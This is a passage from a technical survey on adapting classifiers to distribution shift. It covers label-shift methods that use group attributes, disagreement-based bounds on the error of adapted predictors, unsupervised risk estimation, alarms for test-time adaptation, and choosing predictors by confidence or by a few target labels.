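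The skin images came from ten sites, where the share of melanomas ranged from almost zero to 40%. The attributes were age, sex and location on the body. For the X-rays, Nguyen and colleagues trained on one collection in which 4.9% of images showed pneumonia and tested on two others, with 8.2% and 5.3%. One of the test collections had no age data. GPA mostly beat CoPA on the medical data, although CoPA had access to target labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CoPA's prevalence estimates may overfit.

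CoPA's accuracy also depended on the prevalence estimates. In simulations with 10 to 100,000 label-attribute pairs, more pairs generally gave better results. Assuming that all labels are equally common was generally a bad substitute for the estimates, but using the overall share of each class was acceptable when label and attribute were almost unrelated.

### Later methods

Two 2025 papers by statisticians make the same assumption and use simpler models. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) uses EM to fit a logistic regression for Pr[y | z]. Its method, CPSM, is close to GPA without the neural networks. The paper tests CPSM on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients, with age as the attribute. In one setting, 10% of both age groups had chronic lung disease in training, but 80% of patients over 60 had it in the target domain. Balanced accuracy, the average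 of the accuracies on the two classes, was 52.4% without adaptation, 63.5% with a correction for plain label shift and 84.2% with CPSM.

The closest competitor, SEES, scored 77.4% in that setting. This method, from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), searches for the few features whose link to the label has shifted instead of relying on a person to name them. It did better than CPSM in several settings where the disease was more common in training, and usually did better when both methods started from a neural network. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk produced the shifts by sampling patients, and they leave open how well CPSM works when its assumption is slightly violated.

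Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, use a formula instead of separate group shares. The label's log-odds change by a + b × z from training to target, where z can be continuous. In the bird example, the change is −4.4 on water and +4.4 on land. They fit an ordinary classifier on the training data, then choose the a and b that best account for the difference between the training and target inputs.

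The unlabeled data provably determine the shift if the rest of the input carries information about the label at enough different values of z. This condition is similar to SFB's requirement of an informative anchor, but one can check it on labeled training data. On Waterbirds, with known backgrounds in the target domain, accuracy was 73.8% without adaptation, 90.7% with it, and 93.6% for a classifier trained on target labels. Adaptation recovered about 85% of the gap.

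*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) estimates label prevalence within each demographic group from unlabeled data, corrects the predictions, and then sets a separate decision threshold for each group to satisfy a fairness criterion. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends EM to a family of shifts that includes both label shift and covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of the label given the input does not.

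### Attribute labels in place of complementarity

The table compares what each method needs.

| | SFB | TTLSA | CoPA | GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must stay fixed | Pr[Y \| X_S] | Pr[x \| y, z] | Pr[x \| y, z] | Pr[x \| y, z] |
| Complementary features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attribute labels in training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribute known in target | No | No | Yes | Yes, except for plain label shift |
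| Labels from target | No | No | Yes, with attributes | No |
| Training domains | Several | One is enough | One is enough | One is enough |

The "feverish" note shows how this approach can work without complementarity. The note copies a stable cue, so SFB counts that cue twice. If the note is the attribute, f measures only what the other, stronger cue adds once the note is known. Among patients with the note, 70% have label 1. The stronger cue is right 80% of the time, so it indicates label 1 for 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of them. Only a prevalence of 70% produces 62%, so EM recovers the true prevalence, and accuracy stays at 80%.

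This approach requires someone to know which attribute matters and label it. If hospitals also differ in their scanners and z includes only sex, Pr[x | y, z] changes with the scanner. Adding the scanner to z would make the assumption hold again, but each added property multiplies the number of groups.

A modest violation can cancel the gain. Suppose the digits in the target domain are sloppier, so that shape agrees with the label 65% of the time instead of 75%. Then 38% of the red images have shape 1, and EM estimates that 26% of the red images have label 1, when the true share is 10%. The predictions therefore still follow shape for every image, and accuracy is 65% instead of 90%. SFB would make the same mistake, because its stable predictor would be overconfident in the same way.

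The formula also fails for a group that never occurs in training, because it divides by the group's training share, which is zero. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by assuming that each group's score is the sum of one term for the label and one for the attribute. A model that has seen water birds on both backgrounds and land birds on land can then compute a score for land birds on water. This brings back an assumption similar to complementarity, because it requires that what the image reveals about the bird not depend on the background.

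If nobody recorded the attribute, other measurements may stand in for it. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best target predictor can be found when a hidden subgroup changes in size, provided the training data include suitable extra variables related to that subgroup. Finding it then requires only unlabeled inputs from the target domain.

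## Can a harmful adaptation be detected without labels?

Every method for relearning unstable features can make predictions worse when its assumptions fail, and the drop in accuracy is not directly measurable without target labels. However, we can still count how often the adapted predictor disagrees with a stable one. If we know the stable predictor's error rate, the disagreement rate puts an upper limit on the adapted predictor's accuracy.

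### What disagreement with the anchor proves

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind (Theorem 12). They assume that class shares are the same in training and target, and that the anchor is conditionally invariant, so its error rate is the same in both. For any other classifier,

|change in its error − change in its disagreement with the anchor| ≤ 2 × the anchor's error,

where "change" means the value in the target domain minus the value in a training domain. The target error is the only quantity here that requires target labels, so the formula gives a range for it.

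In colored MNIST, a classifier that learns to predict from color alone has 10% error in training, where color agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 90% error in the target domain. If the anchor is a shape classifier with 75% accuracy, it disagrees with the color classifier on 30% of training images and 70% of target images. This implies that the color classifier's error has risen by 40 points, give or take 50, so its target error could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With a 95% accurate anchor, disagreement rises from 14% to 86%, and the target error must be at least 72%.

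A simpler argument gives a tighter range. Where the classifier and the anchor disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the classifier's target error is at least the target disagreement minus the anchor's error. By similar reasoning, it is at most the sum of the two. This range needs the same assumptions as the theorem's and is never wider, because the theorem bounds the error indirectly, through the training domain, which adds slack.

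| Target error of the color classifier | 75% anchor | 95% anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Range from Theorem 12 | 0% to 100% | 72% to 92% |
| Range from target disagreement alone | 45% to 95% | 81% to 91% |
| Estimate if color is complementary to shape | 90% | 90% |
| True value | 90% | 90% |

The simpler range requires only the anchor's error in the target domain. For a calibrated stable predictor, this error is the average of one minus its confidence on the target cases, even if the class shares have changed.

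The third row of the table assumes complementarity. If shape also errs equally often in both classes, a classifier with error e disagrees with an anchor with error r in a share

D = r + e × (1 − 2r)

of cases. Solving for e gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.90, exactly the true error. But the unlabeled images fit any value from 45% to 95% equally well, so the exact answer comes from the assumption and not from the data.

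Unlabeled data can sometimes refute complementarity, though. If the anchor has several levels of confidence, the bias correction can be run with soft pseudo-labels and again with hard ones, each with its own accuracy. Under complementarity the two results should match. In the example where X_U copies a stable cue, they are 97% and 70%. A match would not prove complementarity, and with a single binary shape feature the two results always match.

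Adaptation is harmful if the adapted predictor is worse than the anchor. The adapted predictor's error is at least D − r, where D is the disagreement rate and r is the anchor's error, so disagreement proves harm only when D is more than 2r. With a 75% accurate anchor, the two would have to disagree on more than half of the cases. The copied cue lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, but this harm goes undetected because disagreement is 38%, just under the 40% threshold. Disagreement alone can never prove that adaptation helped, because the upper bound on the adapted predictor's error, D + r, is never below r.

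### Restricting the test to confident cases

A weak anchor may still be accurate on some cases. Suppose shape is right on 95% of neat digits and 55% of sloppy ones, and half of the digits are neat. In the target domain, the color classifier disagrees with shape on 86% of the neat digits, so its error on them is between 81% and 91%. This shows that color has reversed on the neat digits. The 45% lower bound on its error across all images is too low to show a reversal. Color could in principle behave differently on the sloppy digits.

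Wu and colleagues apply a restricted version of their theorem (Corollary 13) to the cases where the anchor is most confident. They show in another corollary that if a classifier agrees with the anchor on every case in a set, its target error on that set is at most three times the anchor's training error.

As printed, both corollaries allow any set of cases, but they are safe only if the anchor's features determine the set. Suppose color agrees with the label 10% of the time in training and 90% in the target domain, and the set consists of images where shape and color conflict. On this set, shape is wrong less than 4% of the time in training but 75% in the target domain. Choosing cases by the anchor's confidence avoids this problem.

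Wu and colleagues tested the bounds on domain-invariant projection (DIP), a method that matches the overall distribution of features between one training domain and the target. DIP ignores target labels, so it can match a reversed feature by mistake. In a simulation where the anchor was about 80% accurate, the bound for all cases was valid but far too loose to be useful. The bound for the anchor's most confident cases was much tighter, and for some settings it showed that DIP was less than 50% accurate on those cases.

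The second test used rotated handwritten digits with an added white bar whose link to the label reversed in the target domain. The anchor was over 90% accurate in training, and the bound closely tracked DIP's true accuracy. It showed that strong matching penalties had made DIP rely on the bar. JointDIP, which matches features together with the invariant ones, did not fail this way.

The anchor in that test was not exactly invariant, since its accuracy fell from 99.4% in training to 89.1% in the target domain. The general version of the theorem adds a multiple of the deviation term from Wu and colleagues' IW-CIP bound, and computing that term again requires target labels. They also suggest showing experts the confident cases where the two classifiers disagree and asking whether a good classifier should get them right.

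### What a third independent feature adds

The bounds above take the anchor's error rate as known. With three groups of features that are independent within each class, one can estimate the error rates of all three from unlabeled data.

For a feature with accuracy a, let c = 2a − 1, so c is 0.5 for shape and −0.8 for reversed color. Suppose each feature votes +1 or −1, the classes are balanced, and errors are equally common in both classes. Then the average product of two features' votes equals the product of their c values, which is −0.40 for shape and color. Shape and color accuracies of 75% and 10% give this average, but so do 70% and 0%, or 100% and 30%.

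Now add a third feature that is 70% accurate, such as the slant of the digit, with c = 0.4. Its average product is 0.20 with shape and −0.32 with color. Therefore

(c of color)² = (−0.40) × (−0.32) / 0.20 = 0.64,

so color is either 90% or 10% accurate. If shape is still better than chance, it must be 10%, because color mostly contradicts shape. The same calculation gives 75% for shape, without using its accuracy in training. A result far from the training accuracy would be a warning that some assumption has failed.

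Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, prove a much more general version that allows many classes, unequal class shares and losses that depend on confidence. They measure how the outputs based on the three groups vary together, in pairs and all together, and solve for each group's average output in each class. The number of unlabeled cases they need does not depend on the number of input features, but it grows if one class is very rare or if the outputs barely distinguish two classes.

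Unlabeled data cannot reveal a complete swap of the classes, as in Blum and Mitchell's co-training. Steinhardt and Liang therefore report the lowest error over all ways of naming the classes, which equals the true error if the model is still aligned with the correct labels. For learning, they assume a "seed model" that is aligned in this way, much as SFB relies on its anchor.

They tested the method on digit images built to satisfy the assumption. Each image took every third pixel from each of three random images of the same digit. They then dimmed the pixels by an amount that depended on their distance from the center, and increased the distortion step by step. The error estimates from 10,000 unlabeled images stayed accurate throughout. A model relearned from the unlabeled data did worse than the original under mild distortion, but under strong distortion it was far more robust and stayed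 close to an oracle.

Few real datasets have three independent groups. People write the digit 4 in different ways, for example, and the style affects every part of the image. Steinhardt and Liang can handle this if the groups are independent within each style and the model's outputs can be extended to distinguish the styles. They leave open what happens when the groups are somewhat dependent.

### Alarms for models that keep adapting

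Other methods are designed to raise an alarm when a deployed model gets worse. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends such an alarm to models that change at every step. The alarm goes off when a lower bound on the average error over all steps so far exceeds an upper bound on the error on labeled training-domain data by more than a tolerance, such as five points. The bounds hold at all steps at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, 20% in the paper's experiments.

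Without labels, the method flags predictions that look unreliable, usually because the model has low confidence. For classification errors, the lower bound is essentially

share of target cases flagged − share of training-domain cases flagged although correct.

Detecting a harmful adaptation without labels requires an assumption about the flags. The share of target cases that are predicted correctly but flagged must be no larger than the same share in the training domain plus the share of target cases that are predicted wrongly but not flagged. Checking this assumption requires labels from the target domain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes the same assumption as the basis for alarms without labels.

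A predictor that learned shape and color from both colored MNIST training domains would set off this alarm. It is least confident when shape and color conflict, which happens in 32.5% of training images and 70% of target images. The predictor is correct on some flagged images, which make up 21% of the training set. Subtracting this 21% from 70% gives a target error of at least 49%, compared with 15% in training.

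But the guarantee limits false alarms and not missed detections. Suppose a binary classifier uses only color. In training, color is vivid in 80% of images and always predicts their labels correctly, and the classifier guesses on the other 20%, so its error is 10%. If color then reverses completely on the vivid images, the error rises to 90%, but the classifier still has low confidence on the same 20% of images. The lower bound stays at 10%, and the alarm does not go off even though the assumption about the flags holds. Comparing the classifier with a shape anchor would reveal the change.

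The alarm can also be slow, because it tracks an average over time. If a model runs for 1,000 steps at 10% error and then jumps to 90%, the average error takes 67 more steps to pass 15%, even if every error is known.

Schirmer and colleagues monitored four adaptation methods, including Tent and SAR. Under heavy image noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all four, and it did not go off on unchanged data. It also went off when a model collapsed to predicting a single class after they set its learning rate far too high. For methods that adapt only the last layer, confidence was a poor signal, and the distance to the nearest class average worked better.

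*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an earlier alarm that uses a separate model to estimate errors and does not allow for adaptation. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the alarm's assumption did not hold for classification error.

A different approach compares many plausible versions of the model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, call theirs D3M. It has three steps:

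1. Train a network whose last layer is a distribution over possible classifiers instead of a single one.
2. On held-out data from the training domain, draw many classifiers from this distribution and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main predictions. Repeat this to learn the usual range.
3. Do the same on unlabeled target data, and raise an alarm if the highest rate is unusually large.

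An idealized version provably raises few false alarms and detects harmful shifts, but linking its results to actual errors requires the correct labeling rule to be the same in both domains. A reversed feature breaks that condition. The idealized version also considers only classifiers with low training error, so it would not compare a color classifier with a shape predictor that has 25% error.

### Choosing by confidence, or falling back

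A system could choose between a stable predictor and one that uses unstable features, rather than raise an alarm. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method, CosMoS. It calibrates several classifiers on training-domain data, groups the target cases into clusters of about 50 and uses the most confident classifier for each cluster.

On Waterbirds, an ordinary classifier was 97% to 99% accurate when bird and background matched and about 76% accurate when they didn't. A classifier trained for robustness was 93% to 95% accurate when they matched and about 87% accurate when they didn't. CosMoS averaged 91.7% across test sets with different mixtures of these groups, compared with 90.7% for the robust classifier and 90.4% for averaging the classifiers' outputs. It also beat the best single classifier on two other image datasets, by 1.1 and 1.4 points.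 On a text dataset, where clustering did not separate the groups well, averaging the outputs was slightly better than CosMoS.

CosMoS can also choose training settings without target labels. When it was given six versions of the robust classifier, the version it chose most often was the most accurate, or nearly so, in each target group.

Chen and colleagues assume that only the shares of hidden groups change, and they need confidence to reflect accuracy in the new domain. Colored MNIST shows how fragile the reliance on confidence is. A joint predictor that learned both features from the two training domains has 65% confidence when shape and color conflict. The shape predictor has 75%, so choosing by confidence would favor shape and give 75% accuracy in every domain. If color had agreed with the label 95% of the time in training, the joint predictor would have 86% confidence in those conflicts,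 and the system would follow color even in domains where its relationship to the label has reversed.

Confidence is an even worse guide to whether relearning has worked. Adding evidence from color usually makes the joint predictor more confident, whether or not the evidence is sound. In the copied-cue example, the adapted predictor is 94% confident on the cases it newly gets wrong, while the stable predictor is 63% confident on the same cases.

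A cautious system could instead keep the stable predictor's answers unless the corrected color estimate outweighs shape by several standard errors. This protects against errors from small samples, but it doesn't help if an assumption is violated.

Falling back also assumes that the fallback model is sound. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the original, unadapted model as an anchor, with a gate that reduces reliance on the anchor when it is uncertain. The paper's guarantee does not cover an original model that is confident and wrong. The paper tests that case by randomly shuffling the original model's class names. With one network, a vision transformer, the adapted model's error was then about 1.1 points higher than without the anchor, so the gate limited the damage but did not remove it.

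### Spending a few labels on disagreements

A few target labels can settle what unlabeled data cannot, and some cases are much more useful to label than others. Where the stable and adapted predictors give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so a label says nothing about which is better. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the cases where they disagree. With two classes,

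adapted accuracy − stable accuracy = share of disagreements × (2w − 1),

where w is the share of disagreements that the adapted predictor gets right. In the shape-and-color example, the predictors disagree on 30% of target images and w is 75%, so the gain is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15 points.

Suppose someone labels 20 randomly chosen disagreements and the adapted predictor is right in 15 of them. If the two predictors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time (two-sided sign test). Someone labeling images at random would need about 67 labels to find 20 disagreements.

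Twenty labels won't always give such a clear result. When w is 75%, the chance of 15 or more correct answers is about 62%, and 40 labels raise the chance of a significant result to about 90%. But choosing a predictor does not require statistical significance. If we adopt the adapted predictor only when it wins more than half of the 20 cases, the chance of wrongly rejecting this good adaptation is about 1.4%. In the copied-cue example, where the adapted predictor wins only 37% of disagreements, the chance of wrongly accepting it is about 8%.

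This test does not assume complementarity, calibration or a stable anchor, but it requires a random sample of the disagreements. If labelers skip the hard images, the result applies only to the easy ones. With more than two classes, both predictors can be wrong when they disagree, so only cases where exactly one is right count toward the comparison.
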